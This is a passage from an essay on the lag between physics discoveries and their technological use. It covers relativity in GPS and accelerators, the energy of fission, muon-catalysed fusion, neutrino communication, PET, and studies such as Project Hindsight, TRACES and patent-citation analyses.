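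Relativity still saved the engineers work, because without it they might have spent months looking for a fault in a clock that was working properly. Theory will probably matter more as clocks improve, because many small effects then overlap and are hard to separate by measurement. *A Space-Based Autonomous Timekeeping Method Based on Onboard Atomic Clocks* notes that the standard correction works well to about one part in 10¹⁵, but that more precise clocks must allow for the pull of the Sun and Moon.

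GPS reached full operation in 1995, 80 years after general relativity, but very little of that delay came from slowness in applying the theory. Nobody could put a clock in orbit before 1957, and atomic clocks date from the 1950s. The Naval Research Laboratory's satellites before NTS-2 carried quartz clocks, then a rubidium clock in 1974. The Pentagon's joint GPS programme paid for NTS-2 because the armed forces wanted a navigation system. *Stable Clocks and General Relativity* credits GPS to basic research on general relativity and to the work on masers and atomic beams in the 1950s. The clock research deserves much more of the credit, because GPS could not have worked at all without it.

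### E = mc² and the energy of fission

When a uranium nucleus splits, the pieces together weigh slightly less than the original. E = mc² gives the energy released, E, as the missing mass, m, multiplied by the square of the speed of light. Bernstein (2019), in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, quotes Otto Frisch's account of how Lise Meitner used the equation to check their figure of 200 million electronvolts for the energy released. She worked out that the pieces would be lighter by about a fifth of a proton's mass, which is less than a tenth of a percent of the nucleus's mass. A proton's mass is equivalent to 938 million electronvolts, so a fifth of it is about 190 million.

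Frisch had reached the same figure without relativity. Stuewer (2013), in *An Act of Creation*, reconstructs the conversation and finds that Frisch calculated how strongly the two pieces would repel each other. For pieces with Z₁ and Z₂ protons whose centres are d femtometres apart (a femtometre is a millionth of a nanometre), the energy in millions of electronvolts is

1.44 × Z₁ × Z₂ / d

Barium has 56 protons and krypton 36. With the nuclear sizes that physicists assumed in 1939, the centres are about 14.6 femtometres apart when the pieces touch, which gives

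1.44 × 56 × 36 / 14.6 ≈ 199

Early on 13 January 1939, less than three weeks after the conversation, Frisch detected the pieces in a chamber lined with uranium. Frisch (1939) reported in *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* that single pieces deposited at least 70 million electronvolts in the chamber, broadly in line with the prediction of up to 100 million each.

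Robert Serber, who gave the introductory lectures at Los Alamos in 1943, later wrote that the theory of fission does not require relativity. Wellerstein (2014) quotes him and agrees in *A bomb without Einstein?*. Fission fragments move at about 5 percent of the speed of light, where the ordinary formula for kinetic energy is wrong by about 0.2 percent. Wellerstein adds that the Curies, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy were already studying the large energies of radioactive atoms before Einstein's 1905 paper, so the research that led to fission did not start from his equation.

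Pössel, in *From E=mc² to the atomic bomb*, attributes the bomb's power to the forces inside a nucleus, which are much stronger than those between atoms. These forces are why uranium releases far more energy than burning coal. The huge factor c² is often given as the explanation, but the same equation applies to coal, where the atoms lose about one part in ten billion of their mass during burning.

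MathPages' *Cosmoclast versus Iconoclast* defends the importance of E = mc² and calls Serber's claim misleading. The energy of the fragments does correspond to lost mass, and people had connected the equation with the hope of releasing vast amounts of energy since at least the early 1920s. The essay also quotes Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, as saying that physicists had used the equation to estimate the bomb's energy but would have measured it anyway.

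The best case for E = mc² is probably its use as a measuring tool, which Pössel also describes. Physicists had spent years weighing nuclei precisely, and the equation let them convert small differences in mass into energies. Frisch's calculation of the repulsion began with two pieces that had already formed, so it could not show whether a uranium nucleus had enough energy to form them. Meitner's figure compared the energy before and after the split, which made their explanation more convincing, though Frisch's measurement soon provided direct evidence.

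None of these calculations could show whether a bomb would work. That depended on the neutrons released by fission, which Meitner and Frisch did not mention in their first paper on the subject. Bernstein credits these neutrons with turning fission from a laboratory curiosity into a serious technology, and their number cannot be calculated from E = mc². *The Los Alamos Primer* (Serber, 1992), the published version of Serber's lectures, covers how readily neutrons split different nuclei, how many neutrons each fission releases and how many are lost to capture. Physicists had to measure these quantities. Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was far too low mainly because they lacked one such measurement.

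### Accelerators and synchrotron light

Relativity matters much more to particle accelerators, because the particles move close to the speed of light. Hospitals use small accelerators to make X-rays for treating cancer, often by giving electrons about 6 million electronvolts of energy. Such an electron travels at 99.7 percent of the speed of light, but Newton's formula would put it at nearly five times that speed. An electric field has to push the electron at the right moment in each section of the machine, so a designer who used Newton's formula would get the spacing of the sections badly wrong.

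A cyclotron, which bends protons into a widening spiral with a magnet, has a related problem. The number of turns a proton makes each second is

f = qB / 2πγm

where q is its charge, B is the magnetic field and m is its mass. The factor γ (gamma) is 1 plus the proton's energy of motion divided by mc². At low energies γ is almost exactly 1, so an alternating voltage with a fixed frequency can push the proton on every turn. At 20 million electronvolts γ is 1.02, and after about a dozen turns at that energy the proton is a quarter of a cycle late. Proton therapy can require 230 million electronvolts, where γ is about 1.25. Designers either make the magnetic field about 25 percent stronger at the edge than in the middle, or lower the frequency as the protons gain energy.

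Builders of small cyclotrons could have found the delay by trial and adjusted the magnet. It is much harder to imagine anyone designing a synchrotron light source in this way. These machines send electrons around a large ring and through rows of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets shake the electrons from side to side, which makes them emit X-rays. If the pattern of magnets repeats every λᵤ metres, the wavelength of the light straight ahead is roughly

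λ = λᵤ / 2γ²

when the magnets are fairly weak. At 6 billion electronvolts γ is about 11,700, so magnets that repeat every 2 centimetres produce light with a wavelength of about 0.07 nanometres, short enough to show how atoms are arranged in a protein or a battery material. Relativity accounts for both factors of γ. From the electron's point of view the row of magnets is 11,700 times shorter, and the electron's motion towards the observer compresses the waves again.

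Engineers at General Electric first saw synchrotron light in 1947, in a machine they had built to accelerate electrons. Accelerator builders mostly regarded it as a waste of energy. The first source built specifically to supply X-rays opened in 1981 at Daresbury, in England. This was 34 years after the observation and 76 years after Einstein published special relativity. Designers need relativity to work out how electrons move at the energies in these sources, though Alfred Liénard had already used Maxwell's equations to calculate the radiation from fast charges in 1898.

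### Why nobody engineers gravity

The whole mass of the Earth slows a clock on its surface by 7 parts in 10 billion, or about one second in 45 years. A wire and a battery can produce enough magnetism to turn a compass needle, but even a planet's effect on time is hard to detect. This effect is proportional to mass, and nobody can gather or move enough mass to make it useful. Engineers can build instruments that detect such effects, including gravitational waves, but cannot generate them at a useful strength.

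Some of these instruments may become practical. Raising a clock by one metre speeds it up by about one part in 10¹⁶, so a sufficiently steady clock can serve as a height gauge. *Research on the modified tri-frequency combination model for determining geopotential* describes how to find the Earth's gravitational potential at a ground station by comparing the frequency of the station's clock with that of a clock on China's space station. This use of general relativity differs from the GPS correction because users want to measure the change in clock rate.

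### Correction, explanation or basis

The table lists relativity as a correction if engineers use it to adjust a device that works on other principles, as an explanation if it accounts for an effect that they could measure and use without the theory, and as a basis if the device needs a relativistic effect to work.

| Case | What relativity contributes | Role | What the technology mainly waited for |
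|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | The expected drift of the clocks | Correction | Rockets, atomic clocks and military funding |
| Nuclear energy | The link between lost mass and released energy | Explanation | The discovery of fission, neutron measurements and factories |
| Hospital accelerators | The timing of the particles | Correction, essential at high energies | Powerful radio and microwave sources |
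| Synchrotron X-ray sources | The very short wavelength | Basis | High-energy electron rings |
| Clocks as height gauges | The change of clock rate with height | Basis, still experimental | Steadier and more portable clocks |

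## Discoveries that have produced no technology

Relativity has practical uses where particles move close to the speed of light or clocks are precise enough to show its effects. Most discoveries in particle physics and gravitation since about 1950 have no direct use, meaning that no device outside research depends on producing or detecting the particle or wave. In each case, the difficulty of using the discovery comes mostly from a physical quantity, such as a particle's lifetime or a signal's strength.

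### Short lives, high energies and weak signals

The W and Z bosons carry the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, published the first observations of them in 1983. Fermilab, near Chicago, announced the discovery of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, in 1995. In 2012, CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a ripple in the field that gives other elementary particles their mass.

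All of these particles decay almost at once. A particle that decays so quickly has no exact mass, and its measured masses spread over a range called the width, Γ. Its average lifetime is

τ = ħ/Γ

where ħ, Planck's constant divided by 2π, is 6.58 × 10⁻²⁵ when energy is in GeV (billions of electronvolts) and time is in seconds. Takahashi (2026), in *Gauge and Higgs Bosons*, lists a width of 2.14 GeV for the W boson, which gives a lifetime of about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds. Light crosses about a twentieth of a proton in that time.

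The Higgs boson lasts about 500 times longer. Theory predicts a lifetime of 1.6 × 10⁻²² seconds, according to Nikhef's *ATLAS experiment finds out more about Higgs boson lifetime*. *Measurement of the Higgs boson total decay width* (2026) reports a width of 3.9 thousandths of a GeV, with a wide margin of error, which implies nearly the same lifetime. In that time, light would travel only about three times the width of a uranium nucleus. Nobody can store such particles or send them from one machine to another.

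They also take a lot of energy to make. A W boson needs at least 80 GeV, which is as much as 400 uranium nuclei release when they split, and all of it has to go into a single collision. At CERN's largest collider, only about one proton collision in a billion produces a Higgs boson. When the particle decays, it releases no more energy than went into making it.

Gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time, last indefinitely but are extremely weak. The first ones that anyone detected, in 2015, came from two black holes that merged over a billion light years away and turned about three times the Sun's mass into waves. By the time they reached the LIGO detectors in the United States, they changed lengths by one part in 10²¹, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres over a four-kilometre arm. An artificial source would be far weaker. A spinning rod radiates gravitational waves with a power of

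P = (32G/5c⁵) × I²ω⁶

where I is its moment of inertia, which depends on its mass and length, and ω is its rate of spin. A steel beam 20 metres long, weighing 490 tonnes and turning four or five times a second, would give off about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ watts.

Neutrinos are easier to produce, and nuclear reactors give them off in huge numbers. Their problem is that they hardly ever hit anything. Razzaghi (2026), in *The Operational Resistance of Neutrinos*, puts the target area that a proton or neutron presents to a neutrino of about 1 GeV at roughly 10⁻³⁸ square centimetres. The Earth contains on average 3.3 × 10²⁴ protons and neutrons per cubic centimetre and is 1.27 × 10⁹ centimetres across, so the chance of a collision on the way through is

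10⁻³⁸ × 3.3 × 10²⁴ × 1.27 × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 24,000.

| Discovery | First published observation | Main obstacle to use |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrino | 1956 | About 1 in 24,000 would interact while crossing the Earth, at 1 GeV |
| W and Z bosons | 1983 | Lifetimes of about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds; 80 and 91 GeV to make |
| Top quark | 1995 | Lifetime of about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds; 173 GeV to make |
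| Higgs boson | 2012 | Lifetime of about 1.6 × 10⁻²² seconds; 125 GeV to make |
| Gravitational waves | 2016 | Change lengths by about one part in 10²¹ |

### A message carried by neutrinos

Because neutrinos pass through almost anything, they could in principle carry messages straight through the Earth, or through sea water to a submarine. *Demonstration of Communication using Neutrinos* (Stancil, Adamson and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of the idea at Fermilab. An accelerator fired a pulse of protons at a carbon target every 2.2 seconds. The collisions produced short-lived particles that decayed into neutrinos inside a long pipe, and 240 metres of rock absorbed everything except the neutrinos. A 170-ton detector was underground, 1.035 kilometres from the target.

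A pulse meant 1 and a missing pulse meant 0. Each pulse used more than 20 trillion protons, but the detector registered an average of only 0.81 neutrino events per pulse. When random events have an average of λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), so about 44 percent of the 1s looked like 0s. If half the bits are 1s, the error rate is

½ × e^(−0.81) ≈ 22 percent

and the experiment matched this closely. Adding up five copies of each bit raises the average to 4.05 events and lowers the error rate to under 1 percent.

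The message was the word "neutrino" in a 40-bit code. The accelerator repeated it for more than two hours, and the team recovered it without errors by combining 15 copies. With an error-correcting code, the link carried about 0.1 bits per second with a 1 percent error rate. At that speed, the word would take nearly seven minutes to send. The link was less than half as long as the telegraph wire that Gauss and Weber strung across Göttingen in 1833.

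Longer distances are much harder because the beam spreads out. Hallsjö (2026), in *Direct Neutrino Communication Through the Earth*, calculates what it would take to send one bit per second over 5,000 kilometres to a 10,000-tonne detector. The beam would be 10 kilometres wide on arrival, and each 1 would need about 5 × 10¹⁶ neutrinos to produce four events in the detector. The neutrinos alone would carry 24.4 megawatts while a 1 was sent. This assumes perfect aim and no false signals, and leaves out the energy the accelerator would waste. On the same assumptions, a digital telephone call at 64,000 bits per second would need an average of about 0.8 trillion watts, more than a fifth of the world's electricity output.

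A neutrino link to a submarine could work at a much lower data rate, but *Interstellar communication. IV. Benchmarking information carriers* (2017) estimates that it would still need tens of megawatts of electricity. Navies can already send slow messages to submerged submarines with very long radio waves. Physicists have also used neutrinos to track a reactor's power from outside the building, but the plant's operators have simpler instruments for that.

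Razzaghi argues that understanding a particle well isn't enough to make it useful, because a technology also needs compact detectors and tolerable energy use. This seems right, but the paper's estimate of 200 million joules per bit is probably too high, because Razzaghi assumes that a thousand-tonne detector contains 10³⁰ target particles, when it would contain about 6 × 10³². Hallsjö's simulation of the Fermilab link gives about 2 million joules of proton energy per correct bit, enough to lift a one-tonne car 200 metres.

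### Muon-catalysed fusion

Physicists have come closer to a useful technology with the muon, a particle like the electron but 207 times heavier. A negative muon can replace the electron in a hydrogen atom and orbit about 207 times closer to the nucleus. It can then hold a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus close together. *Muon-Catalyzed Nuclear Fusion* (Yin, Kou and Chen, 2026) gives their separation as about 280 femtometres, compared with 74,000 in an ordinary hydrogen molecule. Nuclei this close fuse within about a trillionth of a second, without the very high temperatures a tokamak needs. Fusion usually frees the muon, which can then start another reaction.

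The British physicist Charles Frank proposed the idea in 1947, and Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley came across the effect in 1956 while studying muons in liquid hydrogen. But a muon decays after 2.2 microseconds on average, and it sometimes sticks to the helium nucleus that fusion produces. The average number of fusions per muon is

X = 1 / (λ_μ/λ_c + ω)

where λ_μ is the muon's decay rate, λ_c is the rate at which a free muon causes fusions, and ω is the chance of sticking after each one. Yin and colleagues use 455,000 per second, 200 million per second and 0.45 percent, which give

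X = 1 / (0.0023 + 0.0045) ≈ 148

This agrees with the record of 150, give or take 20, from experiments at Los Alamos in the 1980s.

Each fusion releases 17.6 million electronvolts, so 150 fusions per muon yield about 2.6 GeV. But making one muon takes about 5 GeV, because an accelerator fires protons at a target and most of their energy does not go into making muons. The energy gain is therefore about 0.53, and breaking even would take 284 fusions per muon. A power station that turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity would need about 710 fusions per muon just to run its own accelerator.

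Even if muons never decayed, making λ_μ zero in the formula, sticking alone would limit each muon to about 222 fusions, still short of 284. The formula therefore does not support the claim in Roe's *We Need Undirected Research* that a slightly longer muon lifetime would have made muon-catalyzed fusion a practical route to fusion power. Other estimates of the limit are lower. NEI Magazine assumes 1 percent sticking, which gives about 100 fusions, and *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) gives 80 to 170.

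Progress therefore depends on reducing the sticking or making muons with less energy. Measured sticking in dense fuel is typically 10 to 50 percent below theoretical predictions, which gives some reason to hope it can be reduced. Collisions may be knocking muons loose in a way that theorists have missed. To investigate, Kalow, Hinchen and colleagues (2026), in *The MuFusE Large-Volume Diamond Anvil Cell for Exploring Muon-Catalyzed Fusion*, squeezed deuterium and tritium between two diamonds in a Swiss muon beam. They reached 933 megapascals, about 9,200 times atmospheric pressure and three times the previous record for tritium under steady pressure, set in 1956. Their paper describes the cell and does not report a new number of fusions per muon.

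In *Direct Observation of muonic molecules in resonance states*, Toyama, Azuma and colleagues (2026) used X-rays to identify short-lived molecules that form as a step toward fusion. The molecules contained only deuterium, but the results agreed very well with theory, according to AlphaGalileo's *Researchers directly observe muonic molecules critical to muon catalyzed fusion*.

A simulated source would make muons with less energy, at 3 GeV each, according to a developer's slides published by ARPA-E (2025), the US government's energy research agency. Each muon would then need to catalyze about 170 fusions, close to the 1980s record, to release as much energy as it took to make. Nobody has shown that a real source would perform as well.

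Yin and colleagues project at least 300 fusions per muon from a combination of untested methods, including aligning the spins of the muons and fuel nuclei. For one case that relies on this alignment alone, they report 292 fusions, just above break-even, but their formula gives only 214 for the same inputs.

Heavier particles can release more energy but decay even sooner. In *Quark-level analogue of nuclear fusion with doubly-heavy baryons*, Karliner and Rosner (2017) calculated that fusing two particles that each contain a bottom quark would release about 138 million electronvolts, nearly eight times as much as fusing deuterium with tritium does. But creating the two particles takes at least 11 billion electronvolts, about 80 times the energy released. The particles last only about a trillionth of a second, so nobody could stockpile them for a bomb. According to Scientific American, Karliner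 said he would not have published the idea if he had seen any military use for it.

### The argument from effective field theory

The physicist Sean Carroll gives a general reason to expect more cases like these. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), he argues that physicists already know all the particles and forces that noticeably affect everyday life. He calls the laws that describe them the Core Theory, which consists of general relativity and the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and every force except gravity.

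The argument relies on effective field theory, a way to describe what happens below a chosen energy without knowing what happens above it. A heavy particle can still influence events at low energy, but its influence usually shrinks in proportion to

(E/M)²

where E is the energy of the process and M is the energy needed to make the particle. In a radioactive decay that releases a million electronvolts, the W boson's mass reduces the weak force by a factor of (1/80,000)², or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is the main reason the force is weak. It also explains how Enrico Fermi could publish a successful theory of such decays in 1934, almost fifty years before anyone observed a W boson.

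Carroll considers the Core Theory reliable up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts and assumes that everyday processes stay below 10⁹. Chemical reactions involve only a few electronvolts, so a new particle at 10¹¹ electronvolts would influence them by about one part in 10²¹.

Light particles need a separate argument, because a small M does not suppress their influence. Carroll uses crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theories that links different reactions. If an electron can bounce off a new particle, an electron and a positron (the electron's positively charged antiparticle) can collide and produce that particle together with its antiparticle, and the strength of the first reaction determines the strength of the second. Physicists have been colliding electrons with positrons for decades, so they should already have found any light particle that interacts strongly with ordinary matter.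 Experiments with delicately balanced weights have also ruled out a new force as strong as gravity at distances above about a tenth of a millimetre.

According to this argument, undiscovered particles must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly coupled to ordinary matter to affect daily life. This conclusion rests on the assumptions that quantum mechanics and special relativity hold at everyday energies, that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one, and that influences pass only between neighbouring points in space. Experiments have tested these assumptions thoroughly, but a failure of any of them at low energy would undermine the argument.

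Carroll's argument is also easier to apply to everyday life than to technology, because engineers can create conditions that hardly ever occur naturally on Earth. A heavy particle could be useful if somebody could make or collect it and it lasted long enough. *Long-lived doubly charged scalars in the left-right symmetric model* (2024) describes a hypothetical particle with twice the electron's charge that could catalyse fusion as a muon does, but without decaying so quickly. Searches of ordinary matter still allow useful amounts of such a particle if it is heavier than about 1,200 GeV. Nobody has observed one, but Carroll's argument does not rule it out.

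The record since 1950 fits his view fairly well. Carroll suggests that the pion, found in 1947, is arguably the most recently discovered particle that anyone has put to use. Hospitals tried pion beams on tumours in the 1970s and 1980s but did not adopt them widely.

### Positrons and the case for waiting

These discoveries may need more time, and leaving them out of a count of lags would bias it toward short lags, a censoring problem. By the end of 2026, the W and Z bosons had been known for 43 years and the Higgs boson for 14. Superconductivity took about 69 years to reach hospital scanners, so someone judging it after 43 years, in 1954, could have concluded that it was useless.

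Experts have wrongly dismissed technologies before, but those mistakes are weak evidence that the W boson will become useful. Roe cites Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power and the senior physicists who told Townes that the maser was a waste of time. Both technologies used effects that laboratories could already produce, or soon would, with modest equipment. Unlike the W boson, the neutron, which made atomic power possible, lasts about 15 minutes outside a nucleus and enters other nuclei easily.

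Computational Complexity's *Physics of Everday Life* (2019) suggests that leading thinkers in many periods, including the ancient Greeks and physicists after Newton, would also have said they understood the everyday world. That may well be true, and it is a good reason for caution. But physicists in 1890 could not explain why the Sun shines or why copper conducts electricity and glass does not. No comparable everyday puzzle now seems to require a new particle.

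The positron is a better precedent for a discovery that becomes useful only later. Paul Dirac's theory of the electron led him to predict it in 1931, and Carl Anderson found it in cosmic rays in 1932. Few people could have guessed that it would be useful in medicine, since a positron is destroyed soon after it enters ordinary matter.

Positron emission tomography (PET) uses that destruction as a signal. A patient receives a sugar-like substance that contains radioactive fluorine-18, and active tissues such as tumours absorb more of it. The fluorine gives off positrons, which travel a millimetre or so before they meet electrons. Each pair turns into two gamma rays of 511,000 electronvolts each, which travel in nearly opposite directions. When two detectors in a ring around the patient register gamma rays at the same moment, the source must lie on the line between them. A computer combines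 millions of these lines into a picture.

Doctors in Boston were using pairs of detectors to locate brain tumours by the early 1950s, about 20 years after Anderson's discovery of the positron. Ring-shaped scanners that produced computed images followed in the 1970s, but PET became common in hospitals only in the 1990s. Widespread use required suitable tracer chemicals, better detectors, cheap computing and small cyclotrons to make the radioactive fluorine.

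The positron had physical advantages that the newer particles lack, though. It does not decay in empty space, and some radioactive atoms emit it, so hospitals don't need an accelerator at the bedside. No known material emits Higgs bosons. The W boson is involved in PET because it carries the weak force, which makes fluorine-18 decay, but hospitals need to know only the isotope's half-life of 110 minutes, which they could measure without knowing about the W boson.

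Materials governed by known laws can also behave unexpectedly, as the ceramic superconductors of 1986 did, because it is extremely difficult to calculate how huge numbers of electrons act together. Carroll accepts this in his Preposterous Universe post *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010), which describes "how the basic laws play out in complicated ways" as a jagged and unpredictable frontier. Transistors, lasers and superconducting magnets all came from this kind of physics, so it seems a much more likely source of new technology than heavier particles.

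### Spin-offs

Building particle physics experiments has produced useful technologies, which defenders of the field often cite, but those technologies did not depend on what the experiments discovered. Hospital accelerators are one example, and superconducting wire is another. Fermilab's accelerator ring, completed in 1983, needed so much niobium–titanium wire that manufacturers learned to make it in bulk just as demand for MRI scanners was beginning, and the ring would have needed the same wire if the top quark had not existed.

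PET makes direct use of a discovery, the positron, and some of its detectors were spin-offs from particle physics. In 1977 Alan Jeavons and David Townsend at CERN used such detectors to make a PET image of a mouse.

The best-known spin-off is the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee proposed at CERN in 1989 to help physicists from many countries share information with colleagues at their home universities. The public was using it by the mid-1990s. Roe, who was at CERN in 1989 to work on an experiment at its new collider, recalls that the Web surprised many people there. The collider's discoveries did not contribute to the Web, because Berners-Lee wrote his proposal in March and the machine produced its first collisions that August.

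## What large samples of inventions, papers and patents show

Most histories of technology deal with famous discoveries such as X-rays, fission and the laser, which may not be typical. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to measure the lag across hundreds of research projects or millions of patents. Their averages range from about six years to more than twenty, and much of the difference comes from the starting point each researcher chose and how far back the data went.

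### Hindsight and TRACES

In the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know what it had gained from the roughly $10 billion it had spent on science and technology since 1945. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 systems, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo and a transport aircraft. Each team compared a system with the one it had replaced, listed what was new, and traced each improvement back to the people responsible. The teams spent about three months on each system and documented 710 "events" in all, each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

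About 91 percent of the events were advances in technology, and 9 percent were science. Nearly all of the science was research done for a practical purpose. In a 1967 summary in *Science*, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, put undirected research (research with no practical aim) at 0.3 percent of all events, or about two.

This was bad news for the National Science Foundation, which mainly funds undirected research. It commissioned its own study from a research institute in Chicago. The resulting report, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), covers five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping molecules in frozen gas to study them). About 70 percent of the key events behind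 them were undirected research, 20 percent research for a particular application, and 10 percent development.

The Hindsight teams counted nothing from before 1945, so they covered only the 15 years before Polaris went to sea in 1960. The TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. Their history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, is busiest in the 1930s, and ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers began to use the material.

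Going by the TRACES figures, a study that looked back only 20 years from an innovation would miss 70 percent of the undirected research behind it and 38 percent of the research for a particular application. The table applies this 20-year limit to 100 typical TRACES events, assuming that all the development work fell within it.

| Type of work | All events | Events in the last 20 years |
|---|---|---|
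| Undirected research | 70 | 21 |
| Research for an application | 20 | 12 |
| Development | 10 | 10 |
| Undirected share | 70 percent | 49 percent |

The time limit excludes most of the undirected research, but undirected research still accounts for about half of the remaining events, far more than the 0.3 percent in Hindsight. The limit therefore explains much, but not all, of the disagreement.

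The choice of technologies probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. The Hindsight teams ignored anything a weapon's predecessor had already used, whereas the TRACES researchers chose new products. Each TRACES team also decided for itself which events counted as undirected. Both sponsors got answers that suited them. The Pentagon also learned that it had paid for more than 85 percent of the new knowledge in its weapons.

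In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), Zachary Pirtle and Jared Moore defend Hindsight's cut-off. For each weapon, events become rarer as one goes back beyond about five years before development began. They argue that if the cut-off had hidden a large amount of earlier work, the number of events should have risen further back, towards 1945. But Hindsight's teams relied on old files and people's memories, which may also have made early events harder to find. Pirtle and Moore suggest that basic science matters most when a technology is new and much less once engineers are improving it, which fits the dynamo and the transistor fairly well.

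The Hindsight report warns against drawing conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research. It points out that the engineers used Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law far more often than any of the 710 recent events. Counting events also gives each one the same weight, so the invention of the transistor counted no more than a small improvement to a component.

Project Hindsight is more useful on timing. The median delay between a scientific advance made with a practical aim and its use in a weapon's design was nine years. Some undirected research took 20 years or more, but the study covered only about 20 years, so it could hardly measure delays that long. People usually began work on an idea within days of having it, which suggests that well-funded weapons research involved little idle time. But the sample could not include ideas that nobody took up.

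The teams also found that engineers started projects knowing less than they thought, and that much of the knowledge a weapon needed came from trying to build it. Officials had approved at least three systems after being assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. For one of them, the Lance missile, about 41 percent of the events happened after development had started, compared with 60 percent for the Minuteman II missile.

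As a check, two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately. One examined almost 40 percent more events than the other, and its list included about 90 percent of the other team's events. So the method gave fairly consistent results, even if it was a poor way to measure the value of basic physics.

### Asking firms and measuring productivity

In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield (1991) asked 76 large American firms in seven industries how much the products and processes they introduced between 1975 and 1985 depended on academic research. The firms said that without recent academic research, they would have developed about 11 percent of the new products and 9 percent of the new processes only after a substantial delay, if at all. The average time from the research to the market was about seven years.

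However, Mansfield defined "recent" as within the previous 15 years. He chose this limit to be conservative, and some people in the drug industry told him it was too short. It made little difference to his main calculation, the financial return on academic research, because distant benefits count for very little at high interest rates. At 20 percent a year, a dollar that arrives in 20 years is worth

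1/1.2²⁰ ≈ $0.03

today. But the limit makes a great difference to the lag, because the average of a set of delays that cannot exceed 15 years has to be less than 15. The 21 years from the band theory of semiconductors to transistor hearing aids would have been too long to count.

AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation* summarises Mansfield's 1998 update, which covers 77 firms from 1986 to 1994. More than a tenth of the innovations again depended on recent academic research, and the lag had fallen to about six years.

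The Congressional Budget Office pointed out that Mansfield's estimate that society earned 28 percent a year on academic research omits the benefits of training scientists and some related federal spending. Training also matters for the lag. Hindsight's investigators thought that undirected research had reached the weapons largely through handbooks and what engineers learned at university, and neither route shows up as a recent discovery.

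In a 1990 article, the economist James Adams looked for the effect of science on whole industries. He counted past scientific papers in each field, gave the most weight to fields whose scientists an industry employed, and compared the totals with the industry's later productivity growth. A delay of roughly 20 years fitted best. This is much longer than Mansfield's figure, partly because it runs past the first sale to the point where a technology has spread widely enough to raise output. American factories took about four decades to reach that point with electricity. Adams's estimate is rough because scientific knowledge and industrial productivity both change slowly, and two slow trends can match at several different delays.

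### Following citations from patents to papers

Patents provide a much larger sample. Inventors who apply for an American patent must disclose relevant earlier work, and examiners add more, so a patent usually cites older patents and sometimes scientific papers. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, of Northwestern University, published an analysis of 4.8 million American patents and 32 million papers. They combined the citations within and between the two groups into a single network, according to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of the university's business school.

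They then measured how far each patent or paper is from the border between science and invention. Suppose a patent for a barcode scanner cites a paper on semiconductor lasers. Both are at distance 1. A later patent for a shop till, which cites the scanner patent but no papers, is at distance 2. The laser paper cites an older paper on crystal growth that no patent cites, so the crystal paper is also at distance 2. A paper on quantum theory that only the crystal paper cites is at distance 3. If several routes cross the border, the shortest one counts.

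The delay is the time from a paper's publication to the application for the patent it leads to. If the scanner patent dates from 1975 and the three papers from 1970, 1966 and 1955, the delays are 5, 9 and 20 years.

Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 61 percent of patents link back to a scientific paper through a chain of citations, and 80 percent of papers with at least one citation link forward to a patent. For most of these patents and papers, the chain is two to four citations long. The average delay between paper and patent was 6.66 years for direct citations and 19.62 years for chains of six, so each extra citation added about 2.6 years on average.

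The longer figure is probably the better guide to fundamental physics, because a paper that an inventor cites directly tends to be close to an application already. But a chain of six citations is weak evidence that the invention needed the first paper. Even direct citations vary in importance. In interviews reported in *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023), 36 inventors rated 44 percent of the scientific citations in their patents as important or very important and 34 percent as background.

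Inventions can also depend on physics that their patents don't cite. An engineer who patents an antenna has no reason to cite Maxwell's 1865 paper, because his equations are in standard textbooks. Citation counts may therefore undervalue the oldest and most general theories the most.

A patent date is also a poor proxy for when a technology becomes usable. Lilienfeld patented a field-effect amplifier 38 years before anyone could buy a transistor of that type. Szilard applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, so the lag for nuclear energy would be negative if it were measured from that discovery to the patent.

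### Neglected papers in physics

Some papers go unnoticed for years, even by other scientists. Researchers who study publication patterns call these papers "sleeping beauties". In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, van Raan (2016) found 389 physics papers from 1980 to 1994 that received at most one citation a year for ten years, then at least five a year for the next ten.

Patents cited 62 of these papers, or 16 percent, compared with about 4 percent of all scientific papers. The first patent citation came an average of 13.7 years after publication, with delays ranging from 1 to 29 years. The longest delay was for a 1984 paper on the elasticity of polymer composites, which no patent cited until 2013. Some inventors used a paper before other scientists had begun to notice it.

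The high share is less surprising given that van Raan selected papers that eventually became popular. His sample excludes papers that nobody ever noticed and those that went largely unnoticed for 25 years. It therefore shows that some useful physics goes unread for a decade, but not how much is still unread.

The next table compares the delay in each study with the longest delay that its data could have contained.

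| Study | What the delay covers | Typical delay | Longest delay it could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | Science with a practical aim to weapon design | 9 years | About 20 years |
| TRACES | Undirected research to innovation | More than 20 years | About a century |
| Mansfield | Academic research to the market | About 7 years | 15 years |
| Ahmadpoor and Jones | Paper to patent | 6.7 years if direct; about 20 at six steps | About 70 years |
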